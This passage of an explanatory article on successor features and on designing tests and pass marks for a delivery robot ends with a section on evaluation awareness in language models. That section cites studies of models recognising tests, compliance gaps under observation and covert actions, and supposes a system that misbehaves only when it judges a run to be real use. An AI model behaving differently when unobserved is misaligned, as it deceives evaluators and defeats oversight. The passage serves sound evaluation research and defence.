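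Adding a backup controller to a finished policy can make the policy perform worse. If the controller blocks action z in D, the courier's GPI policy for (1, 0) still walks to D, where it can only exit with a reward of 0, less than either library policy earns. The old successor features don't predict this, so the engineer has to evaluate the robot and the backup controller together.

### A different building

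Successor features are specific to one environment, so they can also be wrong in a different building. Suppose the shelf in C is loose in the customer's building, so taking the two parcels there breaks a vase half the time. Policy 2's discounted total for vases rises from 0 to 0.405, and its return under (1, −10) falls from 1.62 to −2.43. In the engineer's own building, it would have earned 1.62 however heavily she penalised vases.

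*Robust Successor Features* treats a change in the dynamics like a change in the reward. It writes the transition probabilities as a sum of known features weighted by p, and learns an array τ with one row for each feature of the dynamics and one column for each feature of the reward. The estimated value of an action is pᵀτw, where w holds the reward weights, so a new reward changes w and new dynamics change p.

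The formula applies the new dynamics only to the next step. After that, τ still contains what would happen under the dynamics of the library task, so the value is inexact even if the system has learned τ perfectly. The resulting bound on the regret is

2/(1 − γ) · [ φ_max · min(‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1 − γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ · max κ/(1 − γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ]

The minimum and maximum are over library tasks. Here z stands for a task's reward weights, ρ is the largest error in τ, and κ bounds the difference, summed over next states, between the old and new transition probabilities. If κ is 0 for every library task, the bound becomes the earlier one for changes in reward.

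The terms for the dynamics can be very large. Suppose γ = 0.9, φ_max and the length of w are both 1, and every library task misplaces half a percentage point of probability, so κ = 0.01. The middle term alone then allows a regret of 18, although no policy can earn more than 10. Having one library task with nearly the right dynamics doesn't reduce this term, because GPI might take its highest value from another task.

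The experiments use a 3 × 4 grid in which a robot should reach a cell worth +1 and avoid one worth −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the robot sometimes slips sideways. Training used four environments, combining two step penalties (0.02 and 0.2) with two probabilities of moving as intended (65% and 95%). The tests covered 620 combinations, with penalties from 0.01 to 0.2 and probabilities at every whole percentage from 65% to 95%. The results are averages over five training runs.

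| Agent | Training environments | Average error in action values | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 4, both vary | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | the same 4 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust version, rewards only | 2, same dynamics | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust version, dynamics only | 2, same reward | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The agent that trained on one reward had the largest errors in its values but the second-highest share of correct actions. Its errors often left the ranking of actions unchanged, so the value errors alone would poorly predict its behaviour. The share of correct actions also omits how much each mistake matters, since a wrong step next to the −1 cell loses more reward than one elsewhere. In these tests the agents received the true weights for both reward and dynamics, and all movement probabilities lay within the training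 range. A robot in an unfamiliar building would first have to estimate the building's dynamics. In a separate test with estimated weights, the robust version adapted quickly in every environment, while universal successor features adapted only in some.

An engineer with a fixed policy can measure its feature totals in several buildings, but she can't use the corner argument for conditions between those she tested, because the return is linear in the reward weights but usually not in the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot crosses two slippery spots. The first slip pushes it off its path, a second pushes it back, and it breaks a vase if it is off the path at the end. If it never slips or always slips, no vase breaks. If it has an independent 50% chance of slipping at each spot, a vase breaks in half of the runs. She therefore has to test intermediate conditions too, or find a bound on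 how much the return can change between tests.

### Choosing the tests and the pass mark

The engineer must also decide how to combine the results into a verdict. Suppose she scores the GPI policy for (1, 0) under 100 rewards, 99 with no weight on vases and one with a weight of −10. It averages a return of 2.11, compared with 1.62 for policy 2, and beats policy 2 on 99 of the tests. If the weights on vases are instead spread evenly from 0 to −10, it averages −1.46 and does worse than policy 2 on most of the tests. The GPI policy is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how often each type of customer appears in the list.

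Averages also depend on how each reward is scaled. A customer with weights (100, 0) wants the same behaviour as one with weights (1, 0) but counts a hundred times as much in the average. Requiring a minimum return under every reward avoids averaging, but the testers must then choose which rewards to include. If they include every weight vector of length 1, any policy that delivers a parcel or breaks a vase has a negative return under some of them. Setting a pass mark therefore requires judging which customers matter and how badly the robot may serve each of them. Running more tests doesn't replace that judgement, and the reward the designers intended may still be missing from the set.

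If the engineer uses the results to select a policy, the tests become part of its training. One effect is an upward bias, which GPI also has when it takes the highest of many estimates. If she tests 100 equally good policies, and each result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest result will overstate that policy's performance by about 0.125 on average. Testing the selected policy again on new runs removes this bias.

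Choosing a policy by its test results can also do harm when every result is exact. The engineer shipped policy 2 because it had the smallest worst-case regret in tests that counted only parcels and vases. The extra parcels helped its results, but it enters the private room to collect its two parcels in C. With a penalty of 5 for each entry, policy 2 earns 1.62 − 4.5 = −2.88, while policy 1, which she rejected, earns 1.

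Keeping some rewards back for a final test is the standard precaution, but it helps only if those rewards include events other than parcels and vases, not just new weightings of those two. Preferably, someone who hasn't seen the original features should design the test. The test also becomes less useful with repeated use, because if the engineer changes the policy after each failure and runs the same test again, she is training on that test too.

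### Systems that behave differently under test

A stationary policy, one whose rule doesn't change over time, chooses each action with the same probability whenever it is in the same state. Repeating a test in the same state therefore gives a fair sample of its behaviour there. But a laboratory and a home may be different states. If the state includes whether a person is watching, the policy can act differently when nobody is there, without any intention to deceive. For a GPI policy, an engineer can change that part of the state alone, compare the action values again and see whether the choice changes.

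Large language models are not GPI agents, and nobody can list their states or read their choices from a table of successor features. But researchers have measured how well they can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best.

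These scores depend on details of the measurement. Which model wrote the real transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. They also select questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how 25 models complied when their outputs appeared to be under observation and when they didn't. Only five models had a compliance gap above 1%. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing explicit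 remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues, however, similar changes to a model's written reasoning affected how often it took covert actions.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness they measure.

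Scoring more rewards doesn't help if a system behaves differently under test. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it classifies a run as real use, which it does for 10% of test runs and 80% of real ones. Scoring the test runs on a thousand rewards won't reveal the higher rate, because every score is computed from the same unrepresentative behaviour. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing tests that models find hard to recognise, and Li and colleagues' benchmark helps to identify these. After deployment, she can keep counting the same features and compare the totals with those from the tests. A large difference would be a reason to stop relying on the test results, whether the cause is a loose shelf or a system that recognised the test.
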